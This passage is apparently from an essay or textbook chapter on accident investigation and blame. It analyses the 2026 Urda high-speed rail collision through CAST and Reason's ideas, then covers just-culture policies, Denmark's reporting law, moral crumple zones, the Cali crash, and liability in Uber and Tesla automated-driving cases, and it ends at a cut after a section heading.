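It is better to find out what the operator's colleagues actually did. In February 2019 a train driver died in a head-on collision near Castellgalí, in Catalonia. *Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes how Spain's rail accident investigation commission, the CIAF, examined 12 departures before the crash and found irregular movements in nine. Controllers had routinely used exceptional procedures that skipped mandatory checks. They had also dismissed as false a correct signal that the track was occupied. These practices were still unsafe, but replacing one controller would have achieved little, because a replacement from the same control room would very likely have worked the same way.

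### Leveson's procedure

Leveson extends the same questions to everyone with some control over the hazard. Her method is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. She set it out in 2011 and revised it in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). An analyst works through five stages:

1. Define the loss, the hazard behind it and the rule that should have prevented it, for example that a moving train must always be able to stop short of the train in front.
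2. Draw the control structure, from the equipment up to the regulator and the government, with orders going down and feedback coming up.
3. For each level, establish what people there were responsible for, what they did or left undone, what they believed, and why it seemed right to them.
4. Look for weaknesses that run across levels, such as poor communication, or safeguards that have eroded over time.
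5. Recommend changes, and decide who will check that they happen and work.

The procedure has no stage for naming a root cause. It also treats managers the same way as operators, so an analyst who explains a controller's error by the situation can't then attribute a director's error to indifference.

### Urda, 28 October 2026

On the morning of 28 October 2026, a high-speed train ran into the back of a stationary one on the approach to Urda, in the Spanish province of Toledo. The moving train, AVE 2080, belonged to the state operator Renfe, and the other, 6076, to its private competitor Iryo. Both were going from Madrid to Seville, with 538 people aboard in total. The collision killed 69 and injured about 200.

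The line's automatic protection system, LZB, monitors each train's speed continuously and can apply the brakes. When it failed that morning, six trains stopped along about 63 kilometres of track. Traffic then depended on an older system of lineside signals and on formal messages between the drivers and a control centre that Adif, the state company that manages the track, runs at Madrid's Atocha station. The times below come from Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) and, for the AVE's movements, from its *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026).

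| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails |
| 08:36 | Atocha tells the AVE's driver to switch the LZB off and on again and proceed at normal speed |
| 08:41 | Atocha sends the Iryo's driver a message too, but her train stays where it is |
| About 08:43 | The AVE moves off |
| 08:48 | The Iryo's driver reports again that she cannot start |
| 08:51 | The AVE passes kilometre 111 at about 236 km/h |
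| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo at kilometre 118.8, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

The times of the failure and the collision are official, but the times of the messages come from recordings that reached the press within hours. OKDIARIO's *Una juez abre diligencias por la filtración de los audios de Adif* reports that a union of air traffic controllers objected that nobody could tell whether the fragments were complete or in order. The investigators have copies of the original recordings.

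Óscar Puente, then transport minister, said that the 17 minutes between the order and the impact was enough time to notice and correct the mistake. That is true of someone who already suspected a mistake, and the clearest known reason to suspect one was the Iryo driver's report at 08:48. According to Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, a train travelling at 250 km/h needs about three kilometres to stop. At 08:51 the AVE still had nearly eight kilometres to go, so an order to stop that reached its driver by about 08:52 might have been in time.

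The control centre had roughly four minutes to recognise the link between the two trains and reach the AVE's driver. That is ample time for someone who has both trains in mind, but it may not be enough for someone who believes the Iryo is somewhere else or is busy with the other four trains.

### "Inexplicable"

Puente called the control centre's decision "inexplicable" and said the controller had experience and support. The controller should have ordered the AVE to proceed on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle and never above 40 km/h. Igea reports that Puente also said the decision could not be attributed to one person, a remark that most accounts left out.

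A day after the collision, investigators from the AITAT, an independent authority that took over from the CIAF in July 2026, published a note. They wrote that a "chain of faults, instructions and actions" had possibly led to the collision, without the necessary barriers acting. The Spanish is tentative, with a conditional verb and the word *eventualmente* ("possibly"). Newspapers took the sentence as a rebuff to the minister, but La Voz de Galicia's *Transportes elimina las referencias a la «cadena de averías»* (2026) points out that it neither clears the controller nor identifies anyone as responsible.

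The ministry's English version of the note left out the paragraph but kept the warning that all hypotheses were still open. According to Antena 3's *La versión inglesa del informe de Transportes sobre el accidente de Urda*, the omission does not mean the investigators had dropped a hypothesis.

The two statements are compatible, since a wrong order can be one link in a chain, but they lead an investigator to different next steps. If the decision is inexplicable, there is nothing more to find out about it. The AITAT instead promised to examine environmental, organisational and procedural factors (Bustos, 2026, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*).

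By early December the evidence, sorted by the levels that CAST would examine, stood roughly as follows.

| Level | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection | LZB failed, and six trains stopped | Why it failed, and what else failed with it |
| Drivers | One driver challenged the same order | What the AVE's driver saw and understood |
| Controller | Atocha authorised normal running at 08:36 | What the screen showed and what the controller believed |
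| Rest of the control room | The Iryo's driver reported at 08:48 that she could not move | Who heard this, and whether any alarm sounded |
| Adif | A review of restart procedures was unfinished at the end of 2025 | Whether workload or pressure affected the order |
| Regulator and ministry | The regulator knew that the review was unfinished | Whether finishing it would have prevented the collision |

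### What the controller saw, knew and wanted

The largest gap in the evidence is what the controller could see. Infobae's early account, *Un informe de la CIAF alertó del alto riesgo* (2026), has the Iryo standing in the same block, the stretch of track that only one train at a time should normally occupy. A working screen should have shown that block as occupied. But the first incident log listed three faults besides the LZB fault, including a momentary, intermittent loss of information from the track circuits, which detect trains. Libertad Digital, a conservative online newspaper that is very critical of the government, reported this in *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia del accidente* (2026). If the log is right, the controller may have had a wrong indication, or a correct one that looked like another fault, as at Castellgalí. No investigator has said that either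 happened.

Puente's account gives better evidence of what the controller knew. In it, another driver who received the order for normal running replied that it had to be on sight, and the controller agreed at once. Investigators have since confirmed that the driver of a different Iryo train, number 6011, about 50 kilometres away, insisted on going more slowly. If one person gave both orders, the quick agreement suggests that the controller knew the rule but had forgotten to apply it, which Reason would call a lapse. If two people gave them, the substitution test would point strongly to a cause in the control room, because two controllers would have made the same error within minutes.

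The timing of the exchange also matters. If it came after 08:36, the controller had a reminder that the AVE might need the same correction.

The substitution test is less favourable to the AVE's driver, who died in the collision, because another driver had questioned the same order. One comparison is weak evidence, though. Six trains had stopped, and the recordings should show what staff at Atocha told each driver and how each replied. Comparing those replies would be an unusually good substitution test, because none of the drivers knew what was about to happen.

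Police are examining whether the controller was under pressure to get trains moving and avoid further delay. Unions had warned of such pressure for years. According to the controllers' union, one controller had to send 104 formal messages in a single shift, or about one every four and a half minutes if the shift lasted eight hours. The accident happened on a different shift, so the figure shows only that such workloads occur.

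The controller is best placed to fill these gaps but has said little. According to early press reports, the controller gave a statement to police on the day of the accident, but two days later Onda Cero's *El trabajador de Adif que ordenó al AVE reanudar* (2026) reported that the controller had declined to testify for the time being. When the AITAT wrote its note, it had not interviewed any of the drivers or controllers involved because they were not in a fit state. Europa Press' *Secreto de sumario, prohibición de acceder a la zona* (2026) reports that the judge in charge of the criminal case has sealed the file.

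### The rest of the control room, and Adif

Unnamed sources told Igea that at least five people at Atocha should have been monitoring the two trains, including a section controller, a manager for the whole route and the head of the room. Each may reasonably have assumed that another was dealing with the Iryo. A separate computer system also supervises traffic across the high-speed network, but nobody has explained publicly whether it raised an alarm.

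In a statement on 1 December, the Atocha controllers said that traffic had grown since private operators entered the market but the number of staff had not. They asked for a realistic study of staffing and for fewer trains on the Madrid–Seville line when it reopens, according to Telecinco's *El comunicado del Puesto de Mando de ADIF en Atocha* (2026). They have an obvious interest in this explanation, but they could be right. Investigators could check the claim about traffic and staff numbers fairly easily against Adif's records. It would be harder to prove that the shortage affected a particular order on the morning it was given.

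An earlier investigation had examined how drivers and controllers talk to each other. In May 2025, at Cortes de Navarra, an order to hold a train reached the wrong driver, whose train then passed a signal and damaged a set of points. The CIAF listened to 98 conversations between drivers and control centres, some from sections that Atocha manages. According to La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026), both sides systematically broke the rules, with vague identification, messages that nobody repeated back and missing confirmations.

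In its report on that incident, CIAF (2026) quotes the legal rule that a technical investigation must never aim to establish blame. The sample dates from December 2025, so hindsight about Urda can't have influenced it. It also shows that loose wording was normal, so loose wording on the morning of the collision is a poor explanation by itself.

### The warning from Cuenca

At 21:30 on 25 June 2024, a high-speed train bound for Madrid passed a stop signal as it left Cuenca station. Its automatic protection system, the European ERTMS, applied the emergency brake. The driver called the control centre at Albacete, where the controller did not realise that the train had passed a stop signal and authorised it to continue. A few minutes later, a colleague suspected what had happened and had the train stopped and sent back.

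No other train was ahead, and the controller had checked this on the screen before giving permission. In its June 2025 report, the CIAF called this visual check the only effective barrier against a collision. It warned that the barrier was liable to fail because it depended "completely on the human factor", and called for technical measures (quoted in RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2024 del riesgo de choque*, 2026). The commission had found 15 similar cases between January 2023 and March 2025 and described a repeated systemic failure.

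The collision at Urda came 28 months after the Cuenca incident and 16 months after the report on it. In both events, automatic protection had stopped a train and a person set it moving again. However, Cuenca had a different protection system, and the trouble there began when a driver misread a signal.

The CIAF addressed five of its seven recommendations to Adif and its high-speed division. La Voz de Galicia reports that Adif rejected three of them. Adif denies this in a statement summarised in El Periódico de Ceuta's *Adif niega haber rechazado las recomendaciones de seguridad*, and says it gave technical reasons for setting those three aside. The three recommendations have no obvious connection with Urda and concerned switching off one level of ERTMS, an interim use of automatic route-setting, and compatibility between neighbouring sections.

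The more important recommendation was to review how controllers authorise a train to restart after an automatic stop. Adif accepted that its practice needed review, including for LZB, and proposed changes to the rules, but had not completed them by the end of 2025. The evidence therefore best supports criticising Adif for being slow to make the changes.

### What changed in November

On 7 November the AITAT recommended that trains run on sight when they restart after a high-speed line falls back from LZB, its normal protection system, to lineside signals. The measure is provisional and does not prejudge the final report, according to laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista*. The AITAT also wants controllers to check the position of every train already on the line, because the fallback system divides the track into blocks differently. Two trains at a safe distance under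 LZB could presumably be in the same block once it fails. This hazard comes from the change of system, whoever is on duty, and designers could have foreseen it.

Low speed gives the driver a chance to correct a controller's error. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train that needs four kilometres from 300 km/h needs about

4,000 × (40 ÷ 300)² ≈ 70 metres

from 40 km/h, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At Mataró in 2019, a controller sent a train along a wrongly set route during a signal failure. The driver was running on sight, saw the points and stopped.

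The rail safety agency followed on 13 November with guidelines for double validation, according to El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico*. A second qualified person would have to approve critical orders, such as permission to pass a signal, before a controller issues them, and each check would leave a record. Track managers have six months to submit a plan that covers the extra staff.

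A second person's check is much less useful if both people look at the same misleading screen under the same pressure, just as Shell's 11 controls at Monaca were weaker together than they seemed. Double validation and an instruction to run on sight are both administrative controls, whereas the CIAF had asked for technical measures after Cuenca. The government's plan also includes new software for control centres, which could come closer to what the CIAF requested.

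### How far back should an inquiry go?

Reason did as much as anyone to make investigators look beyond the operator, but he later worried that they had gone too far. In *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely in Our Search for the Factors Contributing to Errors and Accidents?* (1999), he argued that remote factors explain little about a particular accident, because many organisations share those factors without having an accident. Only conditions closer to the event distinguish the day of the accident from other days. He also argued that managers can seldom change remote factors, and that investigators will always find more of them if they keep looking.

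This is a strong objection to some explanations of Urda. If the control centre has too few staff, it also had too few on all the mornings when no accident happened. But a constant factor can still raise the rate of accidents. If overload doubles the chance of a wrong order from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, no single day stands out, yet half of the wrong orders would not have happened without it. An investigator has to compare centres or periods with different workloads to show that overload had this effect, which otherwise remains a plausible suggestion.

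Critics also complain that the search for causes has no stopping rule. The order may have resulted from the workload, the workload from staffing, and the staffing from a budget, which has its own causes. Wherever the investigator stops, the choice can look arbitrary or political. Leveson limits the search to people in the control structure who had some duty to keep the trains apart. This helps, but the analyst still decides where the structure ends.

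A more practical rule is to stop when another step back would no longer lead to a better remedy. Suppose that a change *k* steps back from the accident prevents only a fraction r^k of the errors that a direct fix would prevent at one control centre, but takes effect at *n* centres. It does more good than the direct fix if

n × r^k > 1

Adif has three other centres like Atocha, so *n* is 4. If *r* is 0.5, a hypothetical value, a better restart procedure one step back does twice as much good as a fix at Atocha alone, and a change three steps back does half as much good as that fix. Nobody can measure *r* precisely, but an investigator who does the calculation has to explain how each step leads to the next.

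Hindsight also affects judgements about managers. The Cuenca warning is easy to pick out now, but in 2025 it was one passage in one report, alongside seven recommendations of varying merit. A fair inquiry would apply the substitution test to managers too, and find out how long other railways take to revise such a procedure.

Such an investigation also takes staff and time. The AITAT's rail section had filled only 8 of its 15 posts when it took on the Urda investigation, and it was still investigating the January derailment at Adamuz, which killed 46 people, according to El Español's *Bajo la sombra de Transportes y con la plantilla a la mitad* (2026). By 2 December, the AITAT had sent aviation and maritime specialists to Urda, and the line was still closed with no reopening date, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026). The AITAT generally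 has a year to publish a final report.

It is also unclear how much the more elaborate methods add. In 2014, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson analysed a British derailment with three methods, including the accident model on which CAST is based. They found that a simpler model derived from Reason's work also took account of the whole system and produced more concise findings.

A long inquiry need not delay urgent remedies, since the AITAT made its first recommendations on Urda within ten days. At Adamuz, the AITAT looked beyond the broken rail and found that the voltage in the track circuit had dropped the evening before the accident, and that 47 trains had probably crossed the break in about 22 hours. Sur in English's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* reports that a maintenance system recorded the drop but gave no live alert, and that such circuits had detected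 only 18 of 44 broken rails since 2017. Engineers had known about the limitation for years. Replacing the rail at Adamuz would not have fixed the same weakness elsewhere on the high-speed network.

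## Blame: punishment, just culture and legal liability

The accident investigators at Urda may not assign blame, but a judge has opened a criminal case over the same collision. Courts and employers have to decide who should answer for an accident, and often whether to punish the operator. Leveson takes a clear side in *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of her 2011 book: "We design systems in which operator error is inevitable, and then blame the operator". People who agree with her usually have an argument like this in mind:

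1. The environment produced the error.
2. So the operator could not reasonably have acted otherwise.
3. Other people could have changed the environment.
4. So the blame belongs to those people and not to the operator.

The argument fits the accident that opens Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash*. On 1 February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles told a commuter plane to wait on a runway, forgot about it, and cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land there. Thirty-five people died. The tower's ground radar was out of order, and nobody was assigned to check the controller's decisions. In its report later that year, the NTSB attributed the accident to the tower's managers, who had not arranged such a check, and to the FAA's supervision of them. It found that these failures had created the environment in which the controller lost track of the traffic. A threat of prison would not have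 helped the controller remember the waiting plane, but the managers could have assigned a second person to check the controller's decisions.

### Influence is not yet an excuse

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that the environment produced the error to saying that the operator had no reasonable alternative. Suppose a poor display raises the chance of some error from 1 to 10 per cent. Of the errors that operators make with that display,

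(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ 0.10 = 90%

would not have happened with a good one. Yet nine operators in ten use the poor display without making the error. A defence lawyer could quote the 90 per cent, and a prosecutor could point to the nine who managed.

The two figures describe the same facts, and neither shows whether the tenth operator deserves blame. If the other nine checked a second gauge and the tenth didn't bother, the tenth acted worse. But if all ten worked in the same way and each had a 10 per cent chance of a slip, the tenth would be punished only for being unlucky.

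Some operators clearly had an alternative. A reckless operator sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. Pressure from a manager may explain the choice without excusing it, especially if the operator knew a safe way to do the job and had the time and authority to use it.

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, and so have no alternative in the last few seconds, but they did have a choice before getting into the car. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing blame on that earlier choice. Tracing also explains why we judge some impaired people more gently. A junior doctor 24 hours into a shift may react as badly as someone who has been drinking, but the hospital set the doctor's hours.

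Another difficulty is that designers and managers have environments too, which could excuse them in turn. To avoid excusing everybody, we have to ask what each person knew and could have changed at a reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand put the question of cost as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $50 camera in each of a million cars would prevent ten deaths, and we value each at $10 million, the burden is $50 million and the expected loss $100 million. A manufacturer that left the camera out would be negligent on those invented figures, but not if the camera cost $150.

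Designers and operators can both deserve blame for the same accident. A manufacturer may sell a dangerous machine to someone who then uses it recklessly, and the manufacturer's fault doesn't by itself reduce the user's.

### Three kinds of behaviour

Employers need a rule they can apply before anybody goes to court. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argued that people will report their errors only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. He rejected blanket punishment. He also rejected blanket immunity, because colleagues would find it unjust if a reckless person went unpunished. The resulting policy is called just culture. The engineer and lawyer David Marx gave hospitals a widely used version in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001).

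| Behaviour | Example | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the person did not intend the act or misjudged the situation | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | Console the person and separate the vials |
| At-risk behaviour: the person does not see the risk, or believes it is justified | A technician skips a check that everyone skips | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
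| Recklessness: the person knowingly disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk | A pilot reports for duty drunk | Discipline |

In a just culture, the response depends on a person's behaviour, not the harm it causes. A nurse who harms a patient through an honest error gets support, while a drunk pilot faces discipline even if the flight lands safely. This principle is hard to follow in practice because knowing the outcome can sway people's judgment of the behaviour, as it strongly did when anaesthetists judged their colleagues' care.

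Reason offered a sequence of questions for judging how blameworthy a person is. Did the person intend the act and its consequences? Were they under the influence of an unauthorised substance? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was that rule workable? Would a comparable colleague have done the same (the substitution test)? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? The person is more blameworthy if the answers suggest sabotage or a knowing breach of a workable rule, and less so if they suggest that the system led the person into error.

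Airlines have adopted such policies for ground staff as well as pilots. Brugger and Sirucek (2011), in *Just Policy*, describe one that American Airlines applied to errors and violations by its maintenance and engineering employees. *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* describes a more specific protection, the "no fault" go-around policy at many airlines, under which nobody questions a pilot who breaks off a landing. This policy can prevent an accident directly, because a pilot who fears being questioned has a reason to continue a bad approach.

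### Who draws the line

The categories are harder to tell apart in a hearing than in a table, because at-risk behaviour and recklessness can involve the same act and differ only in what the person thought about the risk. The crews at Clairton who cleaned gas valves with water were following a practice that their managers endorsed, so it would hardly be fair to call them reckless, though a manager who wanted to protect the company might still do so.

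Dekker argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. A supervisor who wrote a bad procedure has an interest in finding that the operator broke it. Colleagues understand the work better, but may be too lenient with one of their own. A judge is more independent, but usually knows the least about the job, and already knows how the operator's actions turned out.

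A company's just-culture policy doesn't bind prosecutors. In January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. One pilot dived to avoid the other aircraft, injuring about 100 people, and the two planes narrowly missed each other. Prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervising controller, and in 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld their convictions for professional negligence. Confusing two flight numbers is a typical slip, which an employer with a just-culture policy would not normally punish.

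### Denmark's reporting law

In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed an act that protected controllers and pilots from prosecution and discipline over incidents they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. The act also kept reports confidential and made it an offence not to report.

*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, gives figures for Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider.

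| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| All reports by controllers, per year | 15 | 980 |
| Reports of lost separation, per year | About 15 | 40–50 |

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours, more than in the whole of the previous year.

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report:

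R = N × r

Danish air traffic can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so the share of incidents reported must have risen enormously. If the true number of separation losses stayed about the same, controllers had been reporting at most a third of them. Most of the other new reports presumably concerned lesser events that nobody had bothered or dared to report before.

It is less certain that the promise of protection was responsible. Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and a penalty for not reporting together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. American experience suggests that confidentiality matters a lot. When the FAA began collecting pilots' reports in 1975, few pilots trusted the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the scheme has thrived since.

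More reports don't prove that flying became safer. Reports improve safety only if somebody reads them, finds the hazard and removes it, and the total of 980 doesn't show whether Naviair did this. Accident figures couldn't settle the question, because mid-air collisions are so rare in a country of Denmark's size that the expected number in either year was practically zero. A later fall in reports could mean either fewer incidents or less trust.

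### The case for penalties

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, physicians prominent in the patient-safety movement, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that medicine had taken forgiveness too far. Their main example was hand washing. Hospital staff all know that it prevents infections, yet compliance in most hospitals was between 30 and 70 per cent. Hospitals had first treated this, correctly, as a problem of the environment by installing dispensers and running training courses. Wachter and Pronovost thought that a doctor who still didn't wash despite these measures was making a choice.

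They did not propose to punish slips. Before penalising anyone for failing to follow a safety practice, a hospital would need good evidence that the practice works. It would also have to teach it, make it easy to follow, warn staff of the consequences and audit everybody fairly. Once the hospital had done this, a doctor who persistently failed to clean their hands would lose the right to see patients for one week, and a surgeon who skipped the pause before an operation would lose operating privileges for two weeks.

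This is consistent with just culture, in which repeated and knowing disregard of a serious risk counts as recklessness. Wachter and Pronovost complained that hospitals seldom enforced that part of the policy, particularly against senior doctors.

A critic can reply that 30 to 70 per cent compliance is a sign of a bad environment. If half the staff in many hospitals omit the same step, the substitution test suggests that their replacements would omit it too. A nurse with a full ward may have to clean her hands a hundred times in a shift. Penalties also give people a reason to hide what they do, which would reduce the reporting that just culture is meant to encourage.

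One experiment supports the critics. In a New York intensive care unit, Donna Armellino and colleagues (2012) had remote auditors watch the sinks and dispensers by video. Hand-hygiene compliance was under 10 per cent while the auditors only watched. When the unit began displaying its overall rate to staff almost continuously, compliance rose to about 82 per cent and stayed high for more than a year. The unit displayed results for groups and didn't punish individuals. But this doesn't entirely refute Wachter and Pronovost, because the staff knew that someone was watching and still missed nearly a fifth of the opportunities to clean their hands.

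### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system causes harm, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island, where blame fell heavily on the control room operators.

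On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's November 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the test system was in control, and had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

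The remaining crew member was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators contributed. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

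Elish's idea fits part of this case. Research on vigilance made it predictable that a person alone in a car that nearly always drives well would stop watching, and Uber removed the colleague who might have noticed. The punishment was one-sided, because only the operator got a criminal record. But she was partly to blame. She did have control, since she could have watched the road and braked, and looking at a phone for several seconds at a time is more of a choice than letting one's mind wander.

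The term "moral crumple zone" is easy to overuse. Elish defines it by blame that goes to the wrong person, so one has to establish who controlled what before using it, and an operator's complaint of being a scapegoat is not enough to establish that.

### Cali: four causes and three shares

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely than criminal ones. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The crew had accepted a more direct approach, which left them too little time to prepare. They needed to steer towards the Rozo radio beacon, identified as "R" on their chart. In the flight computer, "R" meant a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. One pilot selected it without checking, and the aircraft turned off course. The crew later turned back towards the runway, but by then high ground lay between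 it and the aircraft.

Colombia's civil aviation authority listed four probable causes in its report, all concerning the crew: poor planning and use of automation, failure to abandon the approach, loss of awareness of the aircraft's position, and failure to go back to basic radio navigation. It listed the mismatch between chart and computer only as a contributing factor, although it found that nobody had told the crew about the mismatch. Another contributing factor was software that removed intermediate points from the display when a pilot selected a direct route.

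American Airlines and its insurers paid about $300 million to victims and families, then sued two suppliers, the software company Jeppesen and the computer manufacturer Honeywell, for a contribution. American admitted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause. According to Flight International, it also alleged that the suppliers had known of the defect for years and had not corrected or announced it. The suppliers answered that a pilot could have retrieved the right beacon with the proper code. CBS News' *Jury* reports that in 2000 a federal jury in Miami held American 75 per cent responsible, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell 8 per cent.

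The verdict does not contradict the Colombian report, because the jury was dividing fault to decide how much each company should pay. The crash would probably not have happened if the crew had checked the selection, or if "R" had meant Rozo in both places. Because both failures were necessary, there is no natural way to divide the crash between them by percentage. The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 to cover the whole bill, and the companies could have been unequally at fault even if the causes had contributed equally. On a $300 million bill, the suppliers' combined 25 per cent would come to $75 million. The FAA received no share because the jury divided fault only among the companies in the case. The Colombian investigators had nevertheless found that the FAA failed to supervise the airline's South American flights as international guidance required.

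An international treaty then limited an airline's liability for each passenger unless there was wilful misconduct, so the families' own cases depended on whether the crew's conduct met that standard. A judge ruled in 1997 that it did, but an appeals court overturned the ruling because a jury should have decided, as CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reports. American maintained that its pilots had never done anything they knew would be deadly. That is probably true, and it shows how the crew could be mainly at fault for the crash without being reckless.

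### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's partial automation. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. With his foot on the accelerator, he went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing a young woman standing beside it and severely injuring her boyfriend.

Drivers had found it hard to hold Tesla responsible for Autopilot crashes. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. In a Florida case where the victims were bystanders, the jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent in August 2025, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*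 (2025). The article also notes that a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would collect nothing in most states, so Tesla might never have to pay damages for the same design if it killed only the company's own customers.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's one-third share is about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the whole compensation, or $387 million, so the $200 million award stands. Michigan Public (2025) reports both positions.

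The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects beside the road would cause needless stops and risk rear-end collisions. Florida law requires courts to judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it, which protects designers from hindsight much as the substitution test protects operators.

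The objection is good against the braking feature but weaker against the other two. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so both features were feasible, even if uncommon. It is harder to know whether they would have saved anyone. Without Autopilot, the driver might have left the phone on the floor until he could stop, or bent down for it anyway. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the appeals court the driver had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. The research on complacency makes this plausible, but it describes drivers in general.

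The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside on 9 November, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

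### Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed on ordinary streets but requires constant supervision. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator fully and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

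Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* summarises their complaint. The software had signalled and begun a left turn when the driver pressed the accelerator, and the car went straight. He held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds and did not touch the brake in the last minute before the crash. Investigators found no stuck pedal, mechanical fault, alcohol or common street drugs. In the preceding weeks, someone had used his phone to search for phrases such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

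If the complaint is right, the argument from cause to blame fails here at the second step, because the driver could have lifted his foot. But pedal data record what his foot did, not what he intended. People sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake, then press harder because the car isn't slowing, and this kind of slip would leave much the same pedal data. The driver also told medical staff that he had passed out, and normal test results afterwards don't rule out a faint. However, the complaint says that he used the accelerator to override the system at a stop sign shortly before, and then increased the pressure gradually, which counts against both explanations. The searches suggest that he wanted the car to drive more boldly, which is very different from wanting to drive at 73 mph towards a house.

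Tesla's responsibility is a separate question. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) points out that "overridden" may mislead, since pressing the accelerator in the Florida car overrode only the speed control and left automatic steering and emergency braking active. It is not settled whether the newer system behaves the same way. The victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself (Fox 26 Houston, *Katy Tesla crash*, 2026). The pedal data are strong evidence that the car did not accelerate by itself.

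Federal regulators are also examining Tesla's software for failing to alert drivers in fog and for breaking traffic laws, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). Neither problem would explain a floored accelerator. It would be more useful to ask the designers why a car that can read the speed limit allows full power for six seconds on a street that is about to end. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, but seldom for that long in such a place. A limit on the driver's override might have saved the woman's life, even if the driver was entirely to blame for pressing the pedal.

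### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

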